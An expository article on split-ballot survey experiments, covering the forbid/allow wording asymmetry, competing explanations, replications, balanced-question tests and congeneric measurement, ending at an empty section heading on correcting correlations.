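# Split-ballot survey experiments and what they teach about equivalent question wordings

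## What a split-ballot experiment shows and what it leaves open

In a split-ballot experiment, random halves of a survey sample get different versions of the same question, and researchers compare their answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference, which survey methodologists call a wording effect. Researchers have run such experiments since at least 1941, mostly on opinion questions, to find out how much a poll result depends on the question's phrasing.

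The classic case is an experiment that Donald Rugg published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1941. *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column Frankovic wrote while she was director of surveys at CBS News, gives the two wordings. Rugg put this question to one half of his sample: "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" For everyone else, "forbid" replaced "allow". (Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues (2011), in *Agree or Disagree?*, quote both versions with "the government" instead of "the United States".) Of the people asked the first question, 75% were against allowing the speeches, but only 54% of those asked the second were for forbidding them, even though anyone who says no to "allow" ought to say yes to "forbid".

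People are more likely to say no to "allow" than yes to "forbid," a tendency now called the forbid/allow asymmetry. Later researchers have found it again in several countries and on other subjects, though not every time.

It is unclear how people with no opinion were counted. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a journal article on how the two verbs affect persuasion, gives the same 75% and 54% as Frankovic, and neither account mentions "no opinion" answers. If the percentages leave those answers out, 25% would have allowed the speeches and 46% would not have forbidden them. If the percentages include them, both shares were smaller, and some of the gap could come from a different number of undecided people in each half. The arithmetic below uses the simpler case, in which everyone counted said yes or no.

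### Why the gap belongs to the wording

Suppose Rugg had put the "allow" question to one city and the "forbid" question to another. The cities might differ in politics, in schooling or in what the local newspapers had printed that week, and any of these could explain 21 points. Random assignment removes the difficulty. When a coin decides who gets which question, the two halves resemble each other in everything except the wording, apart from accidents of the draw, and this holds for traits that nobody thought to measure. Frankovic does not know how Rugg divided his sample. She suggests that his interviewers may have alternated the questions or flipped a coin; pollsters today can use the last digit of a telephone number or leave the choice to a computer. (Alternation is not strictly random, but it does the job so long as respondents turn up in no particular pattern.)

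Both halves also answer the rest of the questionnaire in the same form, which matters because earlier questions can change the answers to later ones. Kalton and Schuman's (1982) review, *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describes an experiment in which the US National Crime Survey asked a random half of its city sample a series of attitude questions about crime and policing before asking whether they had been victims of crime. In that half, the reported rate was around 20% higher for personal crimes and around 13% higher for property crimes. Two separate surveys can therefore get different answers to an identical question because the questions around it differ, a problem that a split ballot within one survey avoids.

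That leaves the accidents of the draw, and their likely size is easy to work out. As an illustration only, assume 1,000 people in each half. The standard error of the difference between two independent percentages is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of error, about 4 points. The difference of 21 points would then have a range of roughly 17 to 25, nowhere near zero. Even with 100 people in each half the margin would be about 13 points and the gap would still exceed it. The formula assumes simple random sampling, and the way real polls pick their respondents often makes the true margin wider, but hardly five times wider.

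The 21-point gap is a net figure. Each person answered only one of the questions, so the experiment cannot show which individuals would have changed sides under the other wording. At least 21% would have given inconsistent answers by saying no to both "allow" and "forbid". Others might have said yes to both, which would offset some of the inconsistent no answers in the totals. Rugg's percentages are compatible with up to 46% saying no to both questions and 25% saying yes to both, which would make 71% of the sample inconsistent. That extreme is implausible, but it shows how little can be inferred about individuals from the totals. For the same reason, a split ballot with no gap does not prove that every respondent would have answered the two wordings alike.

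### From the question to the answer

Explaining why the wording made a difference requires an account of how people answer survey questions. The most influential one comes from *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000), by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski. In Kamoen and colleagues' summary, the respondent interprets the question, retrieves relevant beliefs from memory, combines them into a judgement, and finally fits that judgement to the answer options, a step called response mapping.

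An imaginary respondent who gets Rugg's "allow" question first has to decide what "public speeches against democracy" covers and what it would mean for the United States to "allow" them. The phrase surely covers a rally in favour of dictatorship, but perhaps also a lecture on the faults of elections. She then recalls her beliefs about the matter. Tourangeau and his co-authors liken this retrieval to sampling, in which the most accessible beliefs come up, so a news report from that morning may influence her more than a conviction she has not thought about for years. This respondent recalls a dislike of such speakers and an attachment to free speech. She concludes that the speeches are bad for the country but that she would not want the police to break them up. Neither yes nor no fits this view very well. She says no because yes sounds like welcoming the speeches, but she might also have said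 no to the "forbid" question.

People with a firm attitude can skip some of these steps by recalling a judgment they have already made. The steps can also overlap, since people may start searching their memory before they have finished taking in the question, or search again if they first recall too little. At the mapping step, some people adjust their answer to make a better impression. The model is most useful as a list of the points where a change of wording could affect the answer.

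### Five explanations that fit the same result

The two wordings may differ in meaning. Rugg leaned toward this explanation. Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, a textbook figure on the experiment, quotes his view that "the 'forbid' phrasing makes the implied threat to civil liberties more apparent". Frankovic adds that "allow" might suggest approval as well as permission. If so, a person can say no to both questions without contradicting herself, just as someone can decline to recommend a restaurant without wanting it closed. Kalton and Schuman found a similar problem in experiments that compared "Do you favour X?" with "Do you favour X or Y?". The answers often differed a great deal, but in a number of cases the mention of Y had arguably introduced a new issue. They also warn that results sometimes diverge substantially even when close reading finds no difference in content.

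Another possibility is ambiguity, where competent readers of the same question can reasonably take its wording in different senses, and the sense affects the answer. Kalton and Schuman give the example of asking how many rooms a home has. People may disagree about whether to count a kitchen used only for cooking, or whether a room with a curtain across it counts as two. A check on the 1966 Sample Census of England and Wales found that one householder in six had reported an inaccurate number. The checkers thought this was mainly because people ignored the detailed census definition and used their own. In Rugg's experiment, some people may have taken "allow" to mean "leave alone" and others to mean "give official permission", while "forbid" had much the same meaning for everybody. Holleman (2006) provides some support for this in *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'*, which reports ten experiments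 on the answer options and finds that the options to "allow" questions have less well-defined meanings than those to "forbid" questions.

Holleman's main explanation, however, is that people arrive at similar attitudes under both wordings but translate them differently into yes and no, which places the cause in response mapping. The leading hypothesis of this kind is that people with moderate views find both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" very extreme, so they answer no to either question, as the imaginary respondent above did. In Holleman's experiments, these extreme connotations accounted for only part of the asymmetry, so she added the vagueness of the "allow" options to her explanation.

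Unlike moderate respondents, some people have no view, or one so unsettled that small changes in the question can change their answer, and they may produce the gap on their own. Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, proposed that the asymmetry comes from indifferent respondents, who answer "no" to both questions because they endorse neither forbidding nor allowing. They reported supporting data from four experiments with 1,008 German adults. Pollsters have good reason to suspect that there are many such people. Kalton and Schuman cite two experiments by Schuman and Stanley Presser about proposed laws that few respondents, if any, could have known of. About 30% still gave an opinion, but the share fell to 10% or less when the question included an explicit "no opinion" option.

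Finally, the answer may be brittle, meaning that it depends on features of the wording that don't change what is being asked. One well-known possible cause is the tendency to agree with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. Schuman and Presser tested this with two opposite statements, one that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and one that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. If content alone drove the answers, the share that agreed with the first would equal the share that disagreed with the second. But 59.6% agreed with the first and only 43.2% disagreed with the second.

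A habit of saying yes would not explain Rugg's result. It would raise the "yes" answers to "forbid" and lower the "no" answers to "allow", so support for a ban should look larger under "forbid", but Rugg found the reverse. If his respondents had this habit, it hid part of the asymmetry. Other incidental features could still have played a role. Reuband (2003), in *Variationen der Permissivität*, repeated the question about speeches in a local German survey and traced much of the difference to the usual wordings leaving the alternative answers unstated.

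We can't infer any of these explanations from the totals. If 54% of Rugg's public would have forbidden the speeches, 25% would have allowed them, and 21% would have said no to either question, we would get exactly his two percentages. The 21% might be careful people who saw that a ban is a stronger measure than a refusal of permission, moderates who were reluctant to give an emphatic yes, or people who had never thought about the subject. Any mixture of these groups would produce the same two percentages, and a larger sample would only make those percentages more precise.

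### Opinions have no records to check against

One might hope to get further by asking which of the two percentages was right. For some questions that is a sensible thing to ask. Kalton and Schuman distinguish factual questions, such as what a person's hourly rate of pay was on 30 September, from non-factual ones, such as whether it is a good idea for older people to share a home with their grown children. With a factual question each individual has a true value, which a researcher can in principle find out from some source other than the person's own report. With an opinion question there is no such source. (The line is not perfectly sharp. Some facts, such as past private behaviour, leave no record, and a question like "Is there street noise in this neighbourhood?" asks for a fact by way of the respondent's evaluation of it.)

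Kalton and Schuman describe a telephone experiment on family income in which one version asked whether the income was more than $5,000, then more than $7,500, and so on until the respondent said no. Another version started at $25,000 and worked down until the respondent said yes. The share reporting an income of $15,000 or more was 37.5% with the rising version and 63.7% with the falling one. That gap is larger than Rugg's, but because each family had an actual income, pay slips or tax returns could show which version was more accurate.

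Studies that make this kind of check, known as validity studies, can rank methods of asking. One compared ways of asking people whether they had ever been charged with drunken driving. In the randomised response technique, a chance device picks which of two questions the respondent answers, and the interviewer does not know which. This technique still left 35% of cases unreported, compared with an average of 48% for the other methods. Without outside data, researchers often assume the direction of the error. For example, if they assume that people tend to forget illnesses, they treat the question that elicits the most reports of illness as the best. This is reasonable, but the ranking depends on the assumption being right.

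No record shows what Rugg's respondents really thought about banning speeches against democracy, and nobody can assume that people overstate or understate their wish for a ban without presupposing the answer. The remaining check is construct validity, which tests indirectly, by looking at whether the answers relate to other variables as theory predicts. Kalton and Schuman did not expect much from it, because a poor fit may be the fault of the theory as easily as of the question, and a good fit may be an artefact of the methods of measurement.

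For this reason researchers on opinion questions have relied mainly on split ballots, which test consistency, not validity. Kalton and Schuman conclude that such research usually fails to identify the best form of a question. A marked difference between two wordings warns the researcher that answers are sensitive to the form. The absence of one gives some reassurance, but two wordings can share the same bias and agree perfectly. Nor does a difference show that either question is faulty. Rugg's figures of 54% and 75% don't establish that the true figure lay somewhere between them, which would follow only if one wording overstated it and the other understated it.

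According to Kalton and Schuman, experienced survey analysts respond by putting little weight on absolute percentages and more on comparisons, such as those between men and women. They assume that the wording shifts all groups by about the same amount, so its effect cancels out. Schuman and Presser named this the assumption of "form-resistant correlation". It often holds reasonably well but sometimes fails. When Schuman and Presser asked people what they most wanted in a job, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement from a printed list, but no such difference appeared when people answered in their own words.

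Whether one of two wordings is the better measure depends on what caused the gap in answers. According to Kamoen and colleagues, if the wording changes how people understand the question or which beliefs they retrieve, they form different judgements, and at least one version does not measure the attitude the researcher intended. If the wording changes only how people map their judgements onto the response options, both versions can be equally valid, and the mistake is to treat a "no" to one as equivalent to a "yes" to the other. Rugg's design cannot distinguish these cases because it yields only one answer per person. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, used correlations between answers to find out where in the answering process the asymmetry begins.

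## Which rewordings change answers, and by how much

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated Rugg's forbid/allow experiment once in 1974 and twice in 1976, and found a similar gap between the two wordings. Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), which summarises their book on the experiments, gives rounded results. Nearly 80% of people asked the "forbid" question opposed forbidding the speeches, while about 55% of those asked the "allow" question favoured allowing them. In Rugg's poll the figures were 46% and 25%, assuming everyone counted answered yes or no. Americans' tolerance of the speeches had risen by 30 points or more, but the gap between the wordings was still about 25 points, close to Rugg's 21.

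Using either wording in both surveys would therefore have measured the change in opinion fairly well, but switching wordings between surveys would not. Comparing Rugg's "allow" figure of 25% with the later "forbid" figure of 80% would have shown a 55-point rise in tolerance. Comparing Rugg's "forbid" figure of 46% with the later "allow" figure of 55% would have shown a rise of only 9 points.

Schuman and Presser found a similar difference when they asked about cigarette advertising on television. Other researchers compared the two verbs in questions about X-rated films, smoking in public places and salt on slippery winter roads. According to *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016), some of these studies found Rugg's asymmetry again, while others found no effect on certain questions or even an effect in the opposite direction. The successful replications include the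 German experiments in *Not forbidding isn’t allowing* and one in *The Forbid-Not Allow Asymmetry* (Waterplas, Billiet and Loosveldt, 1988), based on interviews with about 300 housewives in Flanders.

Most of these questions named only one of the two verbs, so respondents had to supply the alternative. In a local German survey, Reuband (2001), *"Erlauben" vs. "nicht erlauben" oder "verbieten"*, gave some people a choice between "allow" and "not allow" and others a choice between "allow" and "forbid". The share who chose "allow" still varied, even though only the wording of the other option had changed. Reuband's later study traced much of the usual difference to the unstated alternatives, but the 2001 result suggests they don't account for all of it.

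Not every pair of questions using "allow" and "forbid" is a fair replication. Ferenstein's *How Does Language Impact Public Opinion Polls?* describes two national polls he ran at the same time about an Indiana law on businesses refusing service to same-sex couples. In one, 67% opposed a law allowing refusal, and in the other, 60% opposed a law forbidding it. If the two samples were comparable, at least 27% of people would have opposed both laws. Someone who wants the legislature to stay out of the matter can consistently oppose both, so the two questions aren't opposites.

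### A large average with a large spread

Holleman (1999) pooled the forbid/allow research since 1940 in a meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, and found that the asymmetry generalises across questions and experiments. The average effect was "quite large", but the variance in its size was "huge".

Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, explain that in a random set of forbid/allow experiments, most would show the expected effect, but its size would vary greatly and a few would show the reverse.

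Suppose, using invented numbers, that the gap averages 15 points across all the forbid/allow pairs one could write, and that the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 points. About two-thirds of pairs would then have a gap between 0 and 30 points, about one in six would have a gap above 30, and another one in six would have a reversed gap. A thousand more experiments would give us a very precise estimate of the average, but they would not make the pairs any more alike. For a new question about, say, electric scooters on pavements, 15 points would be the best single guess, and it could easily be off by 15 points.

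One way to explain the large gaps is to look for what those question pairs have in common. Holleman found that the size of the asymmetry was related to the complexity of the issue combined with how the question was worded. Kamoen and colleagues repeat her caution about such after-the-fact explanations, because past experiments differ in many ways at once. A study with an unusual topic may also have used an unusual sample or a different kind of interview, and there are too many possible interactions to model. Kamoen's team recommends deliberately varying these features across several smaller studies.

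### Positive and negative words beyond forbid and allow

Kamoen and colleagues tested whether other opposites behave like "forbid" and "allow", using thirteen Dutch word pairs. In twelve split-ballot experiments, a total of 1,619 people read a text and then rated it. The texts included an appeal to stop smoking, a credit card advertisement and a magazine for members of the Dutch Epilepsy Foundation. One version of the questionnaire asked people how far they agreed that the text was, for example, "personal", and another asked about "impersonal". A third used a bipolar scale running from one word to the other.

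Master's students ran the experiments and chose their own samples, settings, scales and question orders. Kamoen and colleagues treated this variation as an advantage, because a wording effect that appears despite it is likely to appear in new studies too.

For five of the thirteen pairs, people judged the text more favourably when the question used the negative word. For example, they were more willing to disagree that a text was "impersonal" than to agree that it was "personal". The average gaps ran from 0.47 to 0.79 points, mostly on seven-point scales. The differences for the other eight pairs were not statistically significant, but all went in the same direction, by between 0.14 and 0.32 points. These eight results are not independent, because largely the same people answered all the questions, but they suggest that "no effect" here often means an effect too small for these experiments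 to establish.

Results from the bipolar scale did not differ significantly from those for the positive word in ten of the thirteen pairs, and the direction of the difference was inconsistent in the other three. Replacing "Is this text simple?" with a scale from "complicated" to "simple" is therefore less likely to change the results than asking whether the text is complicated.

These experiments used a text that people had just read, so nobody had a long-held opinion about it. Holleman and colleagues made the comparison with real political questions and a far larger sample. Before the 2014 municipal elections in Utrecht, the city council and the company Kieskompas built a voting advice application, a website that compares users' policy answers with the parties' positions. Users rated 30 statements on a five-point scale from "completely agree" to "completely disagree". The researchers wrote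 positive and negative versions of 16 of the statements and randomly assigned users to versions.

Six of the 16 rewordings used implicit negation, in which the negative is part of a word's meaning. One statement, for instance, was that the most polluting cars should be "allowed in" the city centre in one version and "banned from" it in the other. The other ten used explicit negation, such as "can cut down" against "cannot cut down" on social work. All the political parties, which had a direct interest in the wording, approved the extra versions before the website opened, an unusual safeguard against unfair wording. The analysis covered 31,112 users, after the researchers removed those under 18, those who finished within two minutes and those who gave the same answer to every statement.

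Both kinds of negation had the expected effect, but it was tiny. With implicit negation, the average rating of the policy rose from 3.03 to 3.08, as if one user in twenty had moved up one point on the scale. With explicit negation, it rose from 2.98 to 3.00. Holleman and colleagues report these differences as effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) of 0.13 and 0.05. Cohen's *d* is a difference divided by a standard deviation, and they used the standard deviation of average ratings across statements. Individual answers to a single statement vary much more, and using their standard deviation instead would reduce the effect of implicit negation to about 0.04.

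Both differences were statistically significant because the sample was so large. If answers varied as much as they did in Utrecht, an ordinary poll with a single pair of statements would need about 8,000 people in each half of the sample for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 points. Most split ballots are far smaller, so even when one shows no difference, an effect like Utrecht's could still exist.

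Holleman and colleagues suggest two reasons why the effect was so much smaller than Rugg's. The five-point scale may have reduced it, since earlier experiments found smaller forbid/allow gaps with finer scales than with a plain yes or no. People who visit such a website may also want good advice and so think harder than people who happen to pick up the phone to a pollster. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it does show that "ban" and "allow" can be nearly interchangeable on average when visitors to such a website answer on a five-point scale.

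The effect on individual statements may have been quite different from the average. Holleman and colleagues report that the wording effect in 80% of questions lies between −0.59 and +0.69 points for implicit negation, and between −0.73 and +0.78 for explicit negation. These ranges can be reproduced from the average effect and the standard deviation of the statements' average ratings, though with the multiplier for a 90% range rather than an 80% one. But that standard deviation mainly reflects differences in how popular the policies are, not how much the effect of rewording varies between statements. Kamoen and colleagues calculate their range for "personal" and "impersonal" in a similar way, getting −0.45 to 1.63 points from an average gap of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.81 between the studies' average ratings. The gap would vary by that amount only if the averages under the two wordings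 had a correlation of about 0.5 across the studies. If texts that seemed personal under one wording nearly always did so under the other, the gap would vary less.

The forbid/allow replications had already shown that the effect differs from question to question, so that conclusion does not depend on these ranges. How much the effect differs for other words is much less certain than the published figures suggest.

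### Words that bring in new content

"Forbid" and "not allow" appear to describe the same act, but in other experiments the new wording clearly refers to something else. The question in those experiments is how much the answers change.

The best-known example is in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Some respondents say whether the country spends too little, too much or about the right amount on "welfare", and others answer the same question about "assistance to the poor". Far more people say "too little" about assistance to the poor than about welfare. "Welfare" brings to mind government programmes and perhaps the people thought to abuse them, while "assistance to the poor" names a purpose that few would reject. Someone can support the purpose and dislike the programmes, so the difference between the groups does not show that anyone was inconsistent.

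Adding an argument to a question can also change the answers. The polling company YouGov randomly split respondents into thirds and asked each third about the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that the average respondent in Britain has no strong view about. One third saw a statement that the UK should leave the convention to have better control over who enters and leaves the country, and 38% agreed while 41% disagreed. Another third saw a statement that the UK should remain so that everyone's basic rights would have strict legal protection, and 61% agreed while 21% disagreed. The last third chose between withdrawing and staying with no argument given, and 20% wanted to withdraw while 48% wanted to stay.

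Compared with the neutral question, the argument about borders nearly doubled support for leaving. The argument about rights raised support for staying by 13 points but barely changed support for leaving. The gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise not have taken a side, since 32% chose neither answer to the neutral question, compared with 18% of those who read the argument about rights. The neutral question also dropped the agree/disagree format, so some of the extra support on each side may have come from a general readiness to agree.

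Not every emotionally loaded word changes survey answers. According to Effortmark, Schuman and Presser compared a question about "abortion" with one about "ending a pregnancy" and found no such effect. Respondents apparently treated the two phrases as the same thing, perhaps because the subject was so familiar that they recognised it under either name.

### Reversed statements and the habit of agreeing

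Researchers can also keep the subject the same and reverse the claim. In Schuman and Presser's crime experiment, 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, but only 43.2% disagreed when the statement said social conditions were more to blame. If everyone else agreed with that second statement, 56.8% blamed social conditions more, so a newspaper could have reported a majority for either view.

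The usual explanation is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing. Under the same assumption, at least 16.4% of people would have agreed with both statements if they had seen both. Careful reasoning would not produce that result, because someone who thinks individuals and social conditions are equally to blame should reject both statements, which would bring the sum of the two shares of agreement below 100% instead of above it.

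Acquiescence is nevertheless hard to identify. Kalton and Schuman noted that psychologists had come to regard it as unimportant in psychological tests, though earlier evidence suggested that surveys of the general public might be different. Schuman and Presser called their chapter on the subject "The Acquiescence Quagmire". Effortmark recounts one of their objections, to a 1960 study that treated contradictory answers to two statements as evidence of acquiescence. The statements were that it is hardly fair to bring children into the world, and that children born today have a wonderful future to look forward to. Schuman and Presser pointed out that a person could reasonably disagree with both, so the statements were not true opposites.

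Studies of reversed statements also conflict with studies of forbid and allow. With forbid and allow, people say no too often for the two wordings to match. Kamoen and colleagues report that studies of other contrasts more commonly find that people say yes too often. In 1967, O'Neill compared positive and negative statements, such as claims that advertising results in "better" or "poorer" products. For most items, people were more likely to agree with the positive version than to disagree with the negative one. Falthzik and Jolson found the same in 1974 for seven of twelve statements, using explicit negations such as "is not beneficial". Javeline found a tendency to agree in five questions on politics and economics in Kazakhstan in 1999.

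These studies used different words, topics and populations, and some of their disagreement may come from how researchers decided which version was positive. Kamoen and colleagues cite a question of Javeline's that called the end of the Soviet Union either a great fortune or a great misfortune. "Misfortune" is a negative word, but the statement containing it is not necessarily negative towards the Soviet Union. Kamoen and colleagues avoided this problem in their own experiments by asking about something neutral ("the text"). In all five word pairs with a reliable effect, the negative wording drew more favourable answers.

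YouGov's second experiment shows how easily the effect of acquiescence can be confused with the effects of other wording changes. One group was asked whether they agreed that the British government was not doing enough to help the people of Ukraine, and 22% did. Another group chose among "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount", and 17% said "too little". YouGov attributes the drop to acquiescence, but only the second group was offered a moderate answer, which also affects how people respond.

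### Changing the answer options

Many people will take a middle position if the question offers one and pick a side if it does not. Kalton and Schuman cite one series of experiments in which an explicit middle option raised the share of neutral answers by 15 to 49%, and another, by Presser and Schuman, in which it raised the share by 10 to 20%. Both ranges are probably in percentage points.

A middle option's effect on the balance between the two sides matters more to a pollster. Suppose 60% favour a policy and 40% oppose it when there is no middle option. If a fifth of each side moves to a new middle option, 48% are in favour and 32% against, and the ratio is still three to two. Presser and Schuman found this pattern in their own experiments and in earlier ones. Kalton and his colleagues did not find it in two of their three experiments with three-point scales, so a researcher can't count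 on recovering the result of the question without a middle option by leaving out the neutral answers.

The order of the options matters much less, at least in the experiments Kalton and Schuman reviewed. When people read the options themselves, they seem slightly more likely to choose the first. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the findings conflict. Rugg and Hadley Cantril gave examples in which people favoured the last option, while the pollster Stanley Payne gave several in which order had a negligible effect. Kalton and his colleagues varied the order of spoken options in four simple questions. If anything, people favoured the first option, but only by around 2%, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

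Replacing a list of options with an open question, which people answer in their own words, is a bigger change. When Schuman and Presser asked what people most preferred in a job, 17.2% chose "chances for advancement" from a printed card, but only 1.8% of open answers fell under the corresponding heading. Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment was chosen by 59.1% from the card, while 21.3% of open answers fell under the nearest equivalent. Nearly 60% of open answers fitted none of the five options on the card.

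A badly chosen list might explain that, so Schuman and Presser wrote a new one from the answers people had volunteered and tried again. The new list still covered only 58% of what people said without a list, and the shares choosing the common categories still differed. Every version used the same instruction to name what one most prefers in a job, so the list caused the effect, presumably by reminding people of some aims but not others.

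### Rewordings that people ignore

Questions such as "Do you favour this law?" mention only one side, and survey handbooks have long advised mentioning both. In *Comparing the Quality of Data Obtained by Minimally Balanced and Fully Balanced Attitude Questions* (2005), Shaeffer, Krosnick and colleagues tested how fully a question needs to state the other side. A minimally balanced question acknowledges it in a word or two, as in whether the government "is or is not" doing enough. A fully balanced question states the opposite view in a complete clause. Payne had argued in 1951 that a bare "or not" might not give the negative side a fair chance.

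In 2002, Shaeffer and colleagues asked two national telephone samples whether the US government was doing enough to protect citizens' rights in the war on terrorism. They randomly split each sample in half and gave each half one of the two versions. The table gives their results alongside some from other researchers, including Hedges's two experiments from 1979.

| Experiment | What the longer version added | Answer compared | Shorter version | Longer version |
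|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' rights, June 2002 | A full statement of the opposite view | Government is doing enough | 67.4% | 66.5% |
| Citizens' rights, December 2002 | A full statement of the opposite view | Government is doing enough | 64.2% | 63.6% |
| Hedges, exercise | "Too little physical exercise" instead of "not" | Gets enough exercise | 73% | 72% |
| Hedges, weight | "Underweight" and "about right" instead of "not" | Is overweight | 33% | 34% |
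| YouGov, Ukraine | "Or disagree" | Agrees that government is not doing enough | 22% | 24% |
| Schuman and Presser, fuel shortage | "Or do you oppose such a law?" | There should be a law on home heating | 38.3% | 29.4% |

In the first five rows the difference is at most two points. The two experiments by Shaeffer and colleagues had between 479 and 585 people in each group. Their combined estimate of the effect is 0.7 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4. This leaves room for an effect of two or three points but rules out anything like the forbid/allow gap. Answers to the two versions also predicted answers to related questions about equally well. Shaeffer and colleagues made nine such comparisons and found a significant difference in one, which could easily be chance.

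The last row is an exception. Mentioning opposition in a question about a law requiring people to lower the heat in their homes during a serious fuel shortage cut support for the law by nearly nine points. Schuman and Presser still concluded from their studies as a whole that adding "oppose" makes little if any difference when a question already clearly implies a negative answer. But a 1996 meta-analysis by Narayan and Krosnick found that balancing a question significantly reduced support for the view that the unbalanced version emphasised.

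The studies may disagree partly because they compared different things. Shaeffer and colleagues started with questions that already included some form of "or not" and found that elaborating on it made no difference. The original fuel question didn't mention the other side at all. It's plausible that mentioning an alternative for the first time sometimes changes answers, but elaborating on it usually doesn't. YouGov's result fits this explanation less well, because the original question about Ukraine mentioned only agreement, yet adding "or disagree" did not lower agreement. However, people who are asked whether they agree may already know that they can disagree.

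Schuman and Presser tried an even more explicit form of balance in two experiments on marijuana. Instead of asking whether its use "should be made legal, or not", they told respondents that some people thought it should and others thought it should not, then asked which view they favoured. The answers did not differ significantly between the two wordings. According to Kamoen and colleagues, Menezes and Elbert also found no significant differences in 1979 between twelve one-sided questions and their bipolar versions. None of these versions named a rival policy, and naming one often does change the answers.

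Extra words can change answers even when they add no content. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments on the question "What health problems have you had in the past year?" Before the same question, the longer version included a statement that it was about health problems in the last year and that everyone in the survey was asked it. People did not give significantly longer answers, but they reported more relevant health problems. The researchers suggested that the repetition helped people understand the question, gave them time to think and made the question seem important. People had to search their memories for facts, so it is easy to see how extra time would help. It might help less when someone is asked for an opinion on marijuana.

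### Predicting the effect of a new rewording

What a rewording adds is a better guide to its effect than how much text it changes. Swapping "forbid" for "allow" can produce a gap of more than 20 points, while an extra clause about citizens' rights did almost nothing. A rewording could well have a large effect if it gives respondents a reason, a new option or an alternative that had not come to mind. A large effect is unlikely if the new words spell out something respondents would have taken for granted, though the fuel question shows that researchers can misjudge what people take for granted.

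The direction of the effect is also hard to predict. Suppose a survey uses a new pair of statements, one saying that a policy is "fair" and the other that it is "unfair". The experiments on negative words suggest that people will seem more favourable to the policy under "unfair", because they are reluctant to endorse a negative word. Acquiescence suggests the opposite, because people who tend to agree with statements will agree that the policy is unfair. The two tendencies may partly cancel out, and researchers cannot tell from the published averages which will be stronger for this policy and population.

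The proportion of published experiments that found an effect is also a poor guide to the proportion of everyday edits that would have one. Researchers chose these pairs of wordings because they expected or hoped to learn something from them, and did not draw them at random from all possible rewordings. A minor edit, such as changing "start" to "begin", is unlikely to be tested in a national survey.

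Finding out whether a particular pair of wordings gets different answers requires a test, and the sample size determines what a null result can mean. For a yes/no question on which opinion is about evenly divided, a test with 1,000 people in each half has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 6 points. Detecting a 2-point gap with the same probability takes nearly 10,000 in each half. If the smaller test finds no significant difference, a researcher could reasonably say that the new wording probably does not produce a gap as large as Rugg's, but not that the two wordings are equivalent.

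## Testing whether two wordings measure the same attitude

Comparing the totals from a split ballot can't establish whether two wordings measure the same attitude, even with a million people in each half. Equal percentages can hide different answers from individuals, and a large gap can appear even when both wordings put people in the same order. The invented scores below show both cases. Five people answer three versions of a question about banning certain speeches, on a scale from 1 (least tolerant) to 7 (most tolerant).

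| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Bram | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Carla | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Dirk | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Els | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Share scoring 4 or more | 40% | 80% | 40% |

The share of tolerant people doubles from A to B, a bigger gap than Rugg's. But everyone's score differs by the same two points, so Anna is still the least tolerant and Els the most. Although A and C have the same percentage and the same average, Dirk comes second under A and last under C. Someone studying which people favour free speech could replace A with B without changing the findings, but replacing A with C would change them completely, and a split ballot would not detect this.

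Correlation is the usual measure of how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1 when the scores rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Here the correlation is 1 between A and B and 0 between A and C.

Gaps in the totals also depend on the setting. In *Hoe makkelijk is een niet moeilijke tekst?*, a Dutch article from 2007, Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh describe an experiment that put "forbid" and "allow" questions about smoking in public places to Germans and Americans, both aloud and in writing. When interviewers asked the questions aloud, the wording had no significant effect in either country. In writing, the Germans showed the usual asymmetry and the Americans the reverse. Each verb presumably means the same thing whether heard or read, so a gap that depends on how the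 question is asked is poor evidence about meaning. Kamoen and her co-authors conclude that a single split ballot, which covers only one setting, is unsuitable for testing explanations of a wording effect.

### Random error and congeneric questions

Real answers never line up as neatly as those to A and B. Someone who gives a 4 today might give a 5 tomorrow without having changed her mind, because she hesitated between the two or misread a word. Such random error lowers the correlation between answers to any two questions, and even between two answers to the same question. If answers to the "forbid" and "allow" questions have a correlation of 0.73, the questions may measure two slightly different attitudes, or one attitude with some random error.

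To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know the reliability of each question, which is the share of the variation in answers that is not random error. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* defines reliability using variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. If the answers have a variance of 2.0, of which 0.4 is random error, the reliability is (2.0 − 0.4) / 2.0 = 0.80.

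Two question wordings can both be reliable yet measure different things, as a bathroom scale and a tape measure do. In their experiments on text ratings, Kamoen and colleagues found that positive, negative and bipolar questions could all produce reliable answers, even though the answers sometimes differed.

Two questions are congeneric if they measure the same underlying attitude, though possibly on different scales and with different amounts of error. The statistician Karl Jöreskog worked out how to analyse such questions in 1971. For "forbid" and "allow", the idea comes down to two equations:

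answer to "allow" = a₁ + b₁T + e₁

reversed answer to "forbid" = a₂ + b₂T + e₂

*T* is a person's tolerance, which is the same in both lines. The two *a* terms can differ, so everybody may score higher on one wording. The *b* terms can differ too, so a given increase in tolerance may raise scores more on one scale than on the other. The *e* terms are random errors, which may be larger for one wording. If *T* stood for a different attitude in each line, the questions would not be congeneric, even if their totals were similar. *Example 12*, from a TIBCO statistics manual, defines two tests as measuring the same trait if people's true scores on them, free of error, are perfectly correlated.

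### Correcting the correlation

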